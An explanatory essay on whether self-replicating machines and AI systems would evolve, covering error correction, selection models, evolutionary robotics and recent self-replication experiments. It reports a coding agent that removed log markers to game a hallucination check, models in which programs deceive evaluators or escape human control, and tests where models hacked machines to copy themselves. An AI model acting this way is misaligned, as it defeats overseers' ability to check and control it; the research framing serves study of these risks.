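The threshold is a serious puzzle for the origin of life. Without repair enzymes, the first molecules could perhaps have been only about 100 letters long, too short to encode one. Later work on real RNA enzymes raised the estimate to several thousand letters. Machines would avoid this problem because their designers could supply error correction from the start.

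Eigen's formula also assumes that mutants survive and compete with the master. If all mutants die immediately, they cannot compete, and the lineage continues as long as each machine leaves at least one perfect copy on average. Engineers who want machines that cannot evolve try to make every mutation fatal.

### A plan that almost never changes

Suppose a machine's plan is 10^12 bits long, about 125 gigabytes, and the copier makes one error per 10^15 bits, so that one copy in a thousand contains an error. By Eigen's formula, this lineage is safe from error catastrophe, because a master with a 5% advantage could have a plan almost 50 times as long before it reached the threshold.

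Machines that made an error in one of every 1,000 copies would still produce some mutants. If a single machine's descendants doubled in number every generation, they would need about 37 generations to reach 100 billion stars. Any one of the final machines would have less than a 4% chance of carrying an altered plan, but the whole expansion would require about 100 billion copies, and about 100 million of those would introduce an error.

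A checksum, a short number calculated from the whole plan, would stop nearly all of these errors. The parent sends it along with the plan, and the new machine repeats the calculation and does not run if the results differ. With a well-designed 256-bit checksum, a random error has about a one in 10^77 (2^−256) chance of leaving the number unchanged. The chance that any of the 100 million errors would get through is about one in 10^69.

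*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) uses this idea to answer Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued that no wise civilization would build self-replicating probes because a mutant might destroy its makers or consume the galaxy. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough to stop any mutant from ever functioning. He points out that ordinary computer memory recharges every bit thousands of times a second, yet hardly any errors escape both detection and correction.

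Greater accuracy also requires few extra resources. If a machine stores three copies of each bit and follows the majority, an error rate of one in a million falls to about three in a trillion. More efficient codes do better still. Ellery and Eiben (2019) note in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* that the error rate falls exponentially as the resources needed for error correction grow linearly.

The figure of one in 10^77 applies only while the checking system works. A fault might make the checker approve every plan it receives, and if the fault were in the machine's own plan, all its descendants would inherit it. Designers might also choose a looser test, since a strict one scraps machines with harmless errors. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers probes that accept small mutations as still "self", as well as mutations that weaken a probe's self-destruct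 code so that it raises the probe's death rate without killing it at once.

### How much selection would be left?

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued that some replicators would hardly evolve at all. Perry Metzger had said that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be like getting rid of gravitation, because limited resources and competitors that pass on their characteristics always create selection pressure. Yudkowsky replied by asking how much pressure they create.

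He based his answer on Price's equation, whose selection term is tiny if the replicators hardly differ or if their differences hardly affect copying. Complex adaptations need a great deal of selection, accumulated over many generations. In his example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and another gene that depends on it can then begin to spread. Companies can't accumulate selection like this because their spin-offs don't resemble them closely enough. If a company has little in common with its great-great-grandparent, selection from more than four generations ago has left almost no trace.

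Self-copying nanodevices, machines built with atomic precision, would have the opposite problem. Yudkowsky supposes that their makers encrypt the instructions so that changing one bit scrambles the whole plan. Some hardware faults might still be inherited. A robot arm that fails to attach one carbon atom might build another arm with the same fault, much as a prion, a misfolded protein, makes other proteins misfold. But he thinks such faults would rarely change the rate of copying much. In his example, a lucky fault reduces the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999.

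With that advantage, the faulty type would take about 100 million generations to double its numbers relative to the others. Yet after about 270 doublings, or three days, a population that started with one device and doubled every 1,000 seconds would need more atoms than the visible universe contains. From then on, new devices could appear only as old ones broke down. Yudkowsky thinks devices made of diamond might last so long that less than one generation would pass before the Sun died.

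This last step depends on how durable the machines are. If they wore out after 1,000 years, as in the colony of quiet machines, a million generations would pass in a billion years. Selection could then have a large effect, provided the machines had heritable differences larger than one part in 100 million.

Yudkowsky's argument is also mainly about complex adaptations, and a reader replied that machines could become dangerous without evolving any. For example, a population might rely on a separate circuit in each machine to switch off replication, and a mutation might disable that circuit in one machine. If the others had stopped at a million, the mutant's descendants would outnumber them after 20 doublings. This requires only that one part stop working, which is much more likely than a useful new part appearing.

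Another reader thought designers would eventually abandon encryption, because an encrypted machine has to keep decrypting its plan and its lineage cannot adapt to new conditions or to anything that attacks it. Encrypted machines may lose to rivals that can adapt. High accuracy would then be stable only where someone could keep such rivals out, as Bostrom's singleton would.

### Designing replicators that cannot evolve

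The encryption proposal comes from guidelines that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, drew up in 1999–2000. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, describe several other safeguards in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Under the "broadcast architecture", a machine carries no complete plan and receives instructions from outside. A machine can also depend on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, or have a built-in termination date.

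Von Neumann meant his self-copying machine to be able to evolve. Freitas and Merkle think a safer replicator could be simpler, because it does not need to be able to build every kind of machine. They also prefer a blueprint, which lists the parts and how they fit together, to a recipe, which lists the steps of construction. A change to an early step in a recipe can alter everything that follows, as a mutation can in an embryo, and this produces a wide range of variants for natural selection to act on.

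In 1989 Merkle recommended that artificial replicators not have sex, because sex lets a lineage acquire useful changes that arose in another. Freitas and Merkle also want brittle designs, in which almost any small change is fatal. Living things tolerate many small changes because they evolved through them, whereas an engineer's design can depend on parts that fit exactly. Machines built this way would multiply and pass on their features without varying, which would make them "units of selection" but not "units of evolution". Ellery and Eiben cite experiments with Avida, a world of self-copying computer programs, as evidence that replication does not guarantee an ability to evolve. A program cannot evolve if every possible mutation stops it from copying itself.

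These proposals are convincing for factories under human supervision, but several would not suit a successor to life. Under the Foresight guidelines, artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment, but a machine on an asteroid would have to. It could not rely on broadcasts from its makers once they were gone, and it would need to find or make any vitamins itself. The remaining options are error correction, brittle designs and limits on the number of generations, though a strict generation limit would end the lineage.

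Ellery and Eiben face a similar difficulty with the machines they hope to build on the Moon. Their kill switches include stopping salt shipments from Earth and withholding metals that the machines would get from a central depot. Neither would work around another star. They also propose error-correcting codes, with a target of one error per 10^15 bits, and a counter that would stop replication after a set number of generations. They still conclude that divergence seems inevitable in a growing population. They write that the codes may slow evolution rather than halt it if the population outgrows its generation limit.

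### Good plans, bad parts

Axel Kowald, who studies ageing at Newcastle University, argues in *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?* (2015) that manufacturing errors would build up until self-replicating probes could no longer reproduce, which would explain why none has reached us. He stresses that this could happen even if the data in the probe's computers never changed, because a slightly inaccurate machine tool makes a slightly worse one, which then makes one that is worse still.

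He compares the probes with ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins. Ribosomes are partly made of protein, so they help build the next ribosomes, and their mistakes can make the next ones less accurate. In mathematical models from the 1970s, ribosomes below a critical accuracy get worse with each generation until the cell can no longer make proteins, while above it the error rate settles at a steady level. Living cells normally operate above that threshold.

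Kowald calls his model of probes a toy. A probe of generation n works at a fraction S of full function, and it needs T years to build a copy:

S = 0.95^n

T = 425/(S − 0.1)

Each generation loses 5% of the function its parent had, and replication stops once function falls to 10%. He assumes that stars are 5 light-years apart and that probes travel at a hundredth of the speed of light, so that each journey takes 500 years. The formulas give the following results:

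| Generation | Distance from home (light-years) | Function | Years to build a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95% | 500 |
| 10 | 50 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 100 | 36% | 1,640 |
| 30 | 150 | 21% | 3,710 |
| 40 | 200 | 13% | 14,900 |
| 44 | 220 | 10.5% | 90,900 |

The probes' function falls below 10% in the 45th generation, so they never spread beyond 225 light-years. They cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years but take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100. If their function did not decline, they would reach 225 light-years in 45,000 years.

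In Kowald's model, any loss greater than zero makes collapse inevitable. He acknowledges that a probe without this defect is possible in principle, but claims that no one would have a reason to build it. He estimates that even without ageing, accidents and disease would limit people to about 1,000 years of life on average, and he assumes that intelligent aliens would live for a few thousand years at most. They would want results from nearby stars, because more distant ones would pose less of a military threat, offer fewer new discoveries and take far too long to reach. High accuracy also slows replication, because it requires more inspections, more rejected parts and more equipment. Sensible designers would therefore choose a faster probe whose descendants eventually fail.

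This reasoning is plausible for short-lived builders. It is much weaker for machines that have outlived their makers, since they might plan for millions of years and would have to keep copying themselves accurately to survive. Kowald's argument also requires every civilization to make the same choice, because a single exception could fill the galaxy.

### What if some copies are better than others?

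Kowald's model has no selection, because every probe in a generation is equally good. Suppose there were also a more careful type of probe that always takes 600 years to build a copy but loses no function. It would fall behind at first, since Kowald's careless probes start at 500 years per copy. But by the fifth generation the careless probes take more than 600 years, and from the eighth generation, 40 light-years from home, the careful lineage is ahead. Only the careful lineage gets beyond 225 light-years. Even if careful probes were very rare at the start, they would eventually make up the whole frontier.

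If copies varied by chance, selection could keep replication going without anyone designing a separate careful type. Suppose each probe builds two copies, one as good as itself and one 10% worse. The average loss is still 5%, but one line of descent loses nothing, so replication never stops. If even the best copy loses 3%, replication stops after 76 generations (about 380 light-years) rather than 45. Selection can prevent a collapse only if some copies are at least as good as their parents.

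Machines could copy themselves accurately because they can measure each new part against the unchanged plan, rather than against the parent machine, and reject or correct the part if it is wrong. Their measuring instruments might drift, but light from a given kind of atom has the same wavelength around every star, so a probe could recalibrate its instruments wherever it went.

Correction doesn't have to be very good to keep a lineage going. Suppose that a perfect machine can correct 10% of each copy's shortfall from full function, and that this percentage falls in proportion to the machine's own function. With Kowald's 5% loss, function settles at about 53%, and the lineage continues indefinitely. If a perfect machine can correct only 5% of the shortfall, function keeps falling and reaches 10% after nearly 190 generations. These figures are only illustrative, but they reproduce the two outcomes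 that biologists found for ribosomes, so Kowald's collapse seems to happen only when there is almost no effective correction.

Selection of this kind would mostly preserve the original design. Machines with bad parts would leave fewer copies, so the population would stay in working order but not necessarily acquire better drills. A few manufacturing faults might speed up copying by chance, and then Yudkowsky's question about the size of the advantage would apply. A lineage with an unchangeable plan could not correct a weakness in that plan, such as an inspection routine that always missed the same fault.

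### Changes that pass every check

A checksum shows whether the plan arrived as the parent sent it. If the parent has rewritten the plan to include a better drill, it can calculate a new checksum, and the offspring will accept the change. Designers could prevent this by requiring a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. But once they are gone, either no one has the key and the plan can never improve, or some machine has it and can redesign the others.

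Local materials are harder to control. Two machines with identical plans might use ores with different impurities and produce motors that behave slightly differently. Ellery and Eiben encounter this problem with the simple neural networks that would control their lunar machines. They want to fix the networks' settings in advance so that the machines cannot learn anything dangerous, but each network may need adjusting to suit its machine's parts. If a machine passed these adjustments on to its offspring, the adjustments would become heritable variation outside the protected plan.

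Learning has the same effect on a larger scale. Freitas and Merkle consider a replicator less safe if it can gather information from many sources, and even less safe if it can pass more of its memory to its offspring. A machine could pass a faster way to refine metal to its descendants without any change to the original plan. Designers could have each new machine start with an empty memory, but every generation would then have to rediscover how to work with the local ore, and a lineage that kept its memory would soon outbreed the others.

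## What happens when machines design their own descendants?

A machine that passes on what it has learned is already designing part of its descendants, and a more capable one might design them almost entirely. The Price equation would still hold, but it doesn't predict the effects of such redesign. In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a more predictive model. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he complained that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions from verbal arguments, although biology and economics are full of formal models. He wanted a model to account for the fact that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and that they can offer these systems contracts, as they do employees, and stop investing in any that shirk. Three papers from 2026 partly meet this demand.

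### A tree with no way back

In standard models of biological evolution, mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. Harris thinks these assumptions don't hold for AI systems that write their own successors, because a program may have little in common with its parent after a single generation. There are also so many possible programs that a lineage would practically never return to an earlier one. The number of programs that would fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. He therefore places the programs on an endlessly branching tree, along which lineages can only move forward.

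Each program has a fixed probability of writing each of its possible successors. People don't control those probabilities, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this amount is the program's fitness. They might base the decision on the program's score on a task or the impression it makes in conversation.

Nothing described so far guarantees that fitness will increase. If the tree had only one branch, each program might write a slightly worse successor, and fitness would fall towards zero because there would be no competing programs for selection to act on. A capable program seems unlikely to keep writing worse successors forever, though Harris points out that a temporary decline could be necessary for long-term success.

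He therefore judges a program by its lineage exponent as well as its immediate fitness. If one unit of the program has grown into Z(s) units of descendants after s generations, then

lineage exponent = limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s increases

The exponent is the average factor by which a lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. Because the average is geometric, bad generations count heavily. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 4 and 1 has an exponent of 2, so it multiplies by 1,024 over ten generations. A lineage with a steady fitness of 2.4 has an exponent of 2.4 and multiplies by about 6,340, even though the alternating lineage has the higher ordinary average, 2.5. When these long-run averages converge to fixed values, any branch with a lower exponent than the whole population eventually shrinks to a negligible share of it.

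A program's exponent already reflects the best its descendants will do, so it can't rise from parent to child. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and every program has two equally likely successors, one better and one worse. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. The better successor, at 1.5, can have descendants that approach 2. The worse one, at 0.5, will never have a descendant that reaches 1, even if every later redesign is an improvement.

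This would be less likely if lineages could learn from each other. A program on the worse branch might copy a rival's code, much as Moravec's Exes adopt parts of one another's constitutions. Harris acknowledges that his model leaves out communication, code merging and strategic behaviour. His programs do not change how they design in response to what other programs or people do.

### When the lower peak wins

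Biologists already knew that immediate fitness can be a poor guide to long-run success. Harris illustrates this with "survival of the flattest". On a fitness landscape, a population on a tall, narrow peak produces some excellent individuals, but most of its mutants fall down the sides. On a lower, broader peak, most mutants still do fairly well. If mutation affects d traits, the population's long-run growth per generation is

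growth = peak height × [2/(2 + v + √(v² + 4v))]^(d/2)

The mutation ratio, v, is the squared size of mutations divided by the squared width of the peak. With two traits, a peak of height 2 and a mutation ratio of 1 give a growth of 0.76, while a peak of height 1 and a ratio of 0.01 give 0.90. If two populations of equal size started on these peaks, the one on the lower peak would outnumber the other by nearly 5,000 to 1 after 50 generations. But with only one trait, the population on the taller peak would grow faster, at 1.24 compared with 0.95. The advantage of tolerating errors grows with the number of traits that errors can spoil.

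Experiments with viruses have confirmed the basic prediction. For machines, it implies that the brittle designs Freitas and Merkle recommend would be at a disadvantage unless copying is very accurate. A brittle lineage that often made errors would waste most of its copies, and a less efficient rival that kept working despite its errors could displace it.

The formula assumes that mutations are as likely to go one way as the other, so Harris doesn't apply it to self-designing programs. But something similar could happen to them. A brilliant program that writes unreliable successors could lose to a mediocre one whose successors are nearly always as good as itself.

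### Keeping a faithful copy

Harris does find that fitness must rise if every program has at least some fixed chance (η) of producing a "locked" copy. This copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges on the highest reachable value, and nearly all programs end up close to it.

Suppose η is 10% and the highest possible fitness is 2. Programs that continue to design put at least a tenth of their descendants into locked lines, so the unlocked population can grow by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation. A locked line with a fitness of 1.9 grows faster, and after 50 generations its size relative to the unlocked population has increased by a factor of about 15. Only locked lines with higher fitness can outgrow it.

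If fitness has no upper limit, locking is not enough. Each new fittest machine can be so fit that its descendants vastly outnumber all the older copies, even if most of its successors are useless. Failures can then repeatedly make up a large share of the machines while average fitness reaches ever higher peaks.

The successful case fits poorly with the expectation that design will replace selection. When fitness has a limit, locked copies, which never design anything, eventually make up almost the whole population. New designs can still appear. In one of Harris's examples, their fitness approaches a limit that none of them reaches, and copies of later designs displace copies of earlier ones. But the designers' share of the population keeps shrinking. In his equations that share never reaches zero, whereas in a real, finite population the last designers could disappear by chance.

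Locked copies must also keep their fitness forever. Copies with a drill suited to rich ore would lose fitness once that ore ran out, and they could not redesign the drill.

### When fooling the evaluator pays

Even if fitness rises as high as it can, people benefit only if they reward what they want. Harris considers a case where fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine ability and one from skill at deceiving human evaluators. He assumes that a program can have any amount of either, and that deceptive programs are as good as honest ones at designing able successors. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population then ends up as able and as skilled at deception as possible.

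For example, if the ablest program had a fitness of 1.5 and the best deception added 0.3, the ratio of able deceivers to able honest programs would grow by a factor of 1.2 per generation. Starting from equal numbers, the deceivers would outnumber the honest programs by more than 100 to 1 after 26 generations.

This follows almost directly from the assumption that deception adds to fitness. Boudry thinks deception currently reduces fitness, and the model can't settle his disagreement with Müller and his co-authors.

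Harris suggests allocating computing power by automatic tests instead of human judgement. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by deceiving people. He also warns that a high average may not prevent a catastrophe if one bad program is enough to cause it. In a population of a billion, a fault in one program per million would affect 1,000 programs.

### Selection, learning and search

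Harris's model shows where a population may end up, but not how quickly it would get there compared with ordinary evolution. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways of adapting to a permanent change in the environment. In its model, individuals choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. A lineage grows fastest if it divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. In the main example, one action used to succeed 40% of the time and now succeeds 60% of the time. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in a way that suits the new odds.

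Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour stays fixed, so this rare lineage has to outbreed the rest. Under Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted lineage also learns, closing 10% of the gap in its behaviour each generation and passing the improvement on. Under agent-directed evolution, it also generates variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. The population takes the following numbers of generations to recover the growth it lost when the odds changed:

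| Growth recovered | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 99.9% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow in this model mainly because the well-adapted lineage starts out so rare. If no lineage had the right behaviour at the start, selection alone could not produce it, because the model has no mutation, but learning still could.

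Learning is faster than selection in the long run only if it closes more than a certain fraction of the gap each generation:

minimum fraction = 1 − e^(−Δ)

Δ is the well-adapted lineage's initial growth advantage. In the example it is 0.081, so learning has to close at least 7.8% of the gap. If learning closed only 1%, the population would need 223 generations to recover 99% of the lost growth, compared with 145 for selection alone.

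Agent-directed evolution does better than Lamarckian evolution partly because Lo and Zhao define it as the same learning plus a step that can only help, since every variant moves in the right direction. Real designers would sometimes make things worse, and if Moravec is right about foresight, they would do so often. Generations may also take longer if a machine has to test its variants one after another.

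Searching also uses resources. If each variant takes 5% as many resources as the rest of the generation, the most efficient strategy is to try nine variants when one attempt could close almost the whole gap, but only three when it could close at most a fifth. If an attempt could close no more than half a percent, it is more efficient not to search. Machines that could direct their own evolution might therefore still leave some hard problems to slower methods.

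Selection continues throughout, but it matters less and less as the learners catch up with the lineage that was well adapted from the start. In this model, design comes to matter more than selection, provided that the machines design for the right target.

### Faster towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator a wrong target. Search and learning approach the wrong target at the same long-run rate as they would the right one, and more variants still speed them up. By the evaluator's measure, the lineage improves steadily, but it never recovers all the growth it lost.

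They cite an incident with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of coding agents that modify themselves. An automatic check looked for markers in the agents' logs to detect when they falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. Harris's advice is therefore limited, because replacing human judges with an automatic check did not ensure that a high score meant good behaviour.

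Selection can correct the mistake if a lineage with the right behaviour survives, but this may take a very long time. If the evaluator in the earlier example had a target of 55% instead of 60%, its machines would get close to that target within about ten generations. The well-adapted lineage would have a growth advantage of only about 0.5% per generation. Starting from one individual in 10,000, it would need about 1,800 generations to become half of the population. A smaller mistake would take even longer to correct.

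This fits Moravec's claim that selection still ultimately determines which machines survive. Selection has little effect while designers are right, but if they all make the same mistake, only a lineage that doesn't share it can replace them. A singleton that checked every machine against one constitution would also face this problem, because it would remove the lineages that might correct an error in that constitution.

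However, the "right" target in this model is whatever makes a lineage grow fastest. Bostrom's eudaemonic minds, which spend resources on leisure and friendship, would count as having the wrong target, and selection would remove the traits he wants to protect.

### Helpfulness as insurance

In his 1863 letter, Butler thought machines would probably treat people kindly because they would depend on us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that dependence is not enough, because selection favours helpfulness only if the helpers' own lineage gains something that its rivals don't. If helpful programs make people richer, and people use their wealth to maintain all programs equally, selfish programs get the same benefit without the burden of helping.

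That advantage could come from shared failures. Copies of the same program often run on the same infrastructure, so one fault can stop them all. If people then prefer to restore the copies that were helpful, being helpful works like insurance. Let p be the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and c the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. Finally, let a be the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to what people can do for it. In the lineage that grows fastest, the share of copies that help is

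share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

A negative result means no copies help, and a result above 1 means they all do. If p is 2%, c is 10%, people choose perfectly and the machines can't restore themselves, the share is 20%. Helping reduces this lineage's growth by 2% in an ordinary generation, but the first shared failure would wipe out a lineage with no helpers. If s falls to 95%, the share drops to about 15%, and if s is below about 86%, no copies help. However well people choose, helping also disappears once the machines can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can.

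Successor technology that could persist without people would have passed this last limit almost by definition, so the model gives little reason to expect kindness from it. But the same reasoning might apply between machines, since a lineage that relied on another for repair after a disaster could gain by being useful to it.

The insurance also works only if copies of a program act independently, so that some are helping when the failure comes, but copies of one program seem quite likely to behave alike. If they all did the same thing in each generation, a mixture of helping and not helping would no longer protect the lineage, which would usually do best by always helping or never helping.

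Even when selection favours some helpfulness, the machines may not become helpful enough for people to survive. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, they reached that level within ten human generations only 52% of the time. Lo and Zhao trace one failure to a lack of early breakdowns, which let the machines multiply before they were helpful enough. In this model, machines that can't restore themselves at all can't drive the human population to zero, because as people decline, the machines lose the help they need to recover.

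People could also punish selfish programs by limiting how often they are copied, but harsher punishment isn't always better. In one example, evaluators misjudge 10% of programs, and helping slows a program's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15% and escaping human control by 20%. Genuine helpers do best only if the punishment removes between about 12% and 56% of a program's copies. If it removes fewer, selfish programs do better, and if it removes more, misjudged helpers lose so many copies that pretenders do better. In Harris's model deception spreads because it earns a reward, but here it spreads because honest programs are sometimes punished by mistake.

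### Has anyone built Cowen's model?

These papers include much of what Cowen asked for. Harris has people decide which programs get more computing power, so programs evolve to please them, but what pleases evaluators may include deception. Lo and Zhao include the decentralised choices Cowen wanted by having a randomly chosen person make each decision about whether to restore a program. They also find that people may stop choosing carefully, because the burden falls on those who do while everyone shares the benefits.

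Cowen argued that a program which understood a contract's terms might work hard to earn the payment, and that much would depend on its attitude to risk. Neither model has real contracts. Their programs don't understand terms or respond to offers, and selection favours the behaviour that makes a lineage grow. Lineages that act as if they disliked risk do better, because a disaster shared by all copies does lasting damage to growth. Cowen expected risk-averse AI systems to shirk somewhat, whereas in Lo and Zhao's model the danger of a shared disaster makes helping worthwhile.

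Cowen also challenged Hendrycks to justify putting the probability of doom above 80%. None of the three papers gives a probability, and Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the quantities they depend on are so hard to estimate.

The models also leave out physical distance. In them, every lineage draws on the same people or faces the same conditions, so a slower one falls behind everywhere at once. In a galaxy, one of Harris's doomed branches might last indefinitely around a star that no better lineage had reached.

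## Do robots and AI systems face selection now?

Harris's self-designing programs and Lo and Zhao's lineages exist only in equations. Real robots and AI systems already meet some of Lewontin's conditions, but which ones they meet depends on what one counts as the thing that multiplies. A robot vacuum cleaner has no offspring, yet its design may go through a dozen versions and end up in a million homes. The main candidates compare as follows:

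| What multiplies | Do copies differ? | Do later copies inherit the differences? | Do the differences affect copying? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial robot's design | Yes, between makers and versions | Yes, when engineers reuse earlier designs | Yes, mainly through sales | Makers and customers |
| A stored design in a robot evolution experiment | Yes, through mutation and mixing | Yes | Yes, through a test score | Experimenters |
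| One AI model's weights | Hardly ever | There is almost nothing to inherit | No | Developers and users |
| A firm's successive AI models | Yes, through retraining and redesign | Partly, along with ideas from rivals | Yes, through sales and imitation | Developers and customers |

Selection acts in three of the four cases, and in all three people do the choosing.

### Robots for sale

The maker of a welding robot builds more of them if the robot sells. Even a robot that works well doesn't build others, and if its wheel wears down, later robots don't inherit the worn wheel. The robots at work in factories are therefore no more an evolving population than the printed copies of a book are. The design, its software and the maker's production methods do evolve.

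In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026) writes that people vary their technology, adopt some tools more than others and teach the results to the next generation, but the tools depend on people to maintain them. Rainey adds that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. A successful robot maker usually gets bigger, and any spin-off it creates may not resemble it much, as Yudkowsky pointed out. Competition among robot makers can therefore remove bad firms without producing a lineage of better ones.

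### Breeding robots in the laboratory

Researchers in evolutionary robotics breed robots on purpose. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes a cycle that works roughly like this:

1. Each robot has a genome, which is a list of numbers. The numbers may describe its body, such as the lengths of its leg segments, or its controller, which is often a small neural network.
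2. The researchers build or simulate the robots and score them on a task.
3. They select the genomes of the best robots, mix them and change some numbers at random.
4. They make new robots from the new genomes and start again.

In most studies, each number directly sets one feature of the robot. Some researchers use an indirect encoding, which is more like the recipes Freitas and Merkle wanted to avoid, so one change can affect many parts.

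John Long and his colleagues used real robots to test the idea that backbones evolved because a stiffer body swims better. Their robot, Tadro, looked like a tadpole and had one light sensor and a flapping tail. Its genome held two numbers, which set the tail's length and stiffness. Three robots at a time competed to reach a light in a water tank and circle it, and the researchers scored them higher for arriving quickly, staying close, swimming fast and not wobbling. After each round, the team made the next generation's tails by hand from gelatine. The experiment ran for ten generations, and Long's team concluded that stiffer tails increased thrust and steady swimming speed.

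With only three robots per generation, chance could easily have determined which tails survived. The sensor and basic body plan also stayed the same. Winfield comments that an experiment like this can show how a backbone improves, but not how one evolves in the first place.

Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller evolved a larger population of 1,000 controllers, in teams of ten, over 300 generations. Their miniature robots pushed food tokens to a nest. One robot could move a small token alone, but moving a large one took several. Robots with unrelated controllers evolved to push the small tokens, which earned each robot the most. Related robots evolved to push the large ones together, even though this lowered their individual scores.

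This agrees with Hamilton's rule, which says that helping spreads when

relatedness × benefit to the receiver > cost to the helper

If a robot gives up one point to earn a teammate three, helping spreads among robots with a relatedness of 0.5, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 1, but not among those with a relatedness of 0.25. This result gives some support to Hendrycks's worry that AI systems might evolve to help each other rather than people. However, the robots evolved this behaviour under a scoring system designed by researchers, and only their controllers evolved, not their bodies.

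Building every generation of robots is slow, so researchers often simulate many generations and build only the best designs. These may perform worse than they did in simulation, because a simulated motor or floor is never quite like a real one. Roboticists call this problem the reality gap.

Winfield calls the whole process "robot husbandry", because people design the first robot, choose the task and decide what counts as success. Some researchers have tried to give up part of this control. In 2012, for example, Nicolas Bredeche and Jean-Marc Montanier described experiments, in simulation and with real robots, in which the environment drove selection. Winfield still considers natural selection very hard to model with robots.

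### When robots have real offspring

*Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) proposed a more demanding standard. Physical objects are born and die, the environment does at least part of the selecting, and individuals decide when and with whom to reproduce. No central program controls the population.

In a weakly embodied system, only the software evolves. A robot might receive a new controller every hour while its wheels and sensors stay the same. In a strongly embodied system, the bodies evolve too. Tadro is hard to classify because its physical tails changed, but people chose which tails to make and made them.

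The main obstacle is reproduction. Robots made of standard modules can assemble copies of themselves if someone supplies more modules, much as von Neumann's imaginary machine used a reservoir of parts. But Eiben and colleagues wrote in 2012 that making the motors, gears and chips inside the modules remained an unsolved problem for self-replication. Winfield's 2024 review still lists the time and resources needed to build robots among the field's limitations. A robot population on an asteroid would have to solve the problem of making its own parts before natural selection could change its drills.

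Eiben and colleagues also wanted a kill switch to shut the population down and a freeze switch to stop it evolving once it had the desired features. They warned that the population might evolve a way around the kill switch, as Ofria's programs did with his test.

### Tests of self-copying

Software avoids the problem of making parts, because a computer can copy a program in minutes. But this alone doesn't make an AI model a Darwinian population. Rainey says current systems have "persistence without descent". A developer retrains a model, keeps the improvements and replaces the old version, so the model changes without any version out-reproducing another. Hendrycks does see selection, because he compares rival models, some of which attract more users and imitators than others. Both descriptions can be right, since they concern different populations.

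A model that could start its own copies would depend less on its developer's choices. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 AI systems, each built around a different openly available model. They told each system to copy itself to a second machine and gave it the access details, but did not explain how to make the copy. An attempt counted as a success only if the copy ran separately and answered a greeting. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and the best two succeeded seven times. Systems with more capable models generally did better.

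*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder task, in which a system first had to gain access to the other machine. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the openly available Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 19% of attempts, and the smaller, newer Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for a version released nine months earlier. But the Claude models could not access their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead.

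Air and colleagues also had the smaller Qwen model copy itself to a machine in another country, and each new copy then tried to do the same. The researchers ended the test after three successful steps, which took less than three hours. Each machine had a deliberate weakness and no other defences, so success rates would presumably be lower on better-protected machines. But newer models have appeared since, and the improvement between versions was rapid.

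In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether small models could spread among cheap household devices. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter, reports that a model called GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices on a simulated network in four of five trials, and seven in the fifth. However, GLM-5.2 was installing a smaller model on the devices rather than copying itself. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, the security researcher Michael Bailey also questions the term "self-replicating", and the article calls the way into the devices trivial. Anthropic suggested that small models that can spread by themselves might be only months away. Bailey expects such models to appear but considers their form and consequences an open question.

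There seems to be no public report of an AI system that has kept a population going outside its owners' control. According to a Czech news article, Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not shown a replicator spreading among real consumer devices.

### From a copy to a lineage

A population of identical copies lasts only if each copy leaves at least one successor, on average, before it stops running. At the 19% success rate of the larger Qwen model, a copy would need between five and six attempts to average one successor. In tests of the third step in a chain, the rate was 6%, so a copy would need about 17 attempts. This assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed and that nobody intervenes. A single successful copy, or even three in a row, therefore doesn't show that a population could sustain itself.

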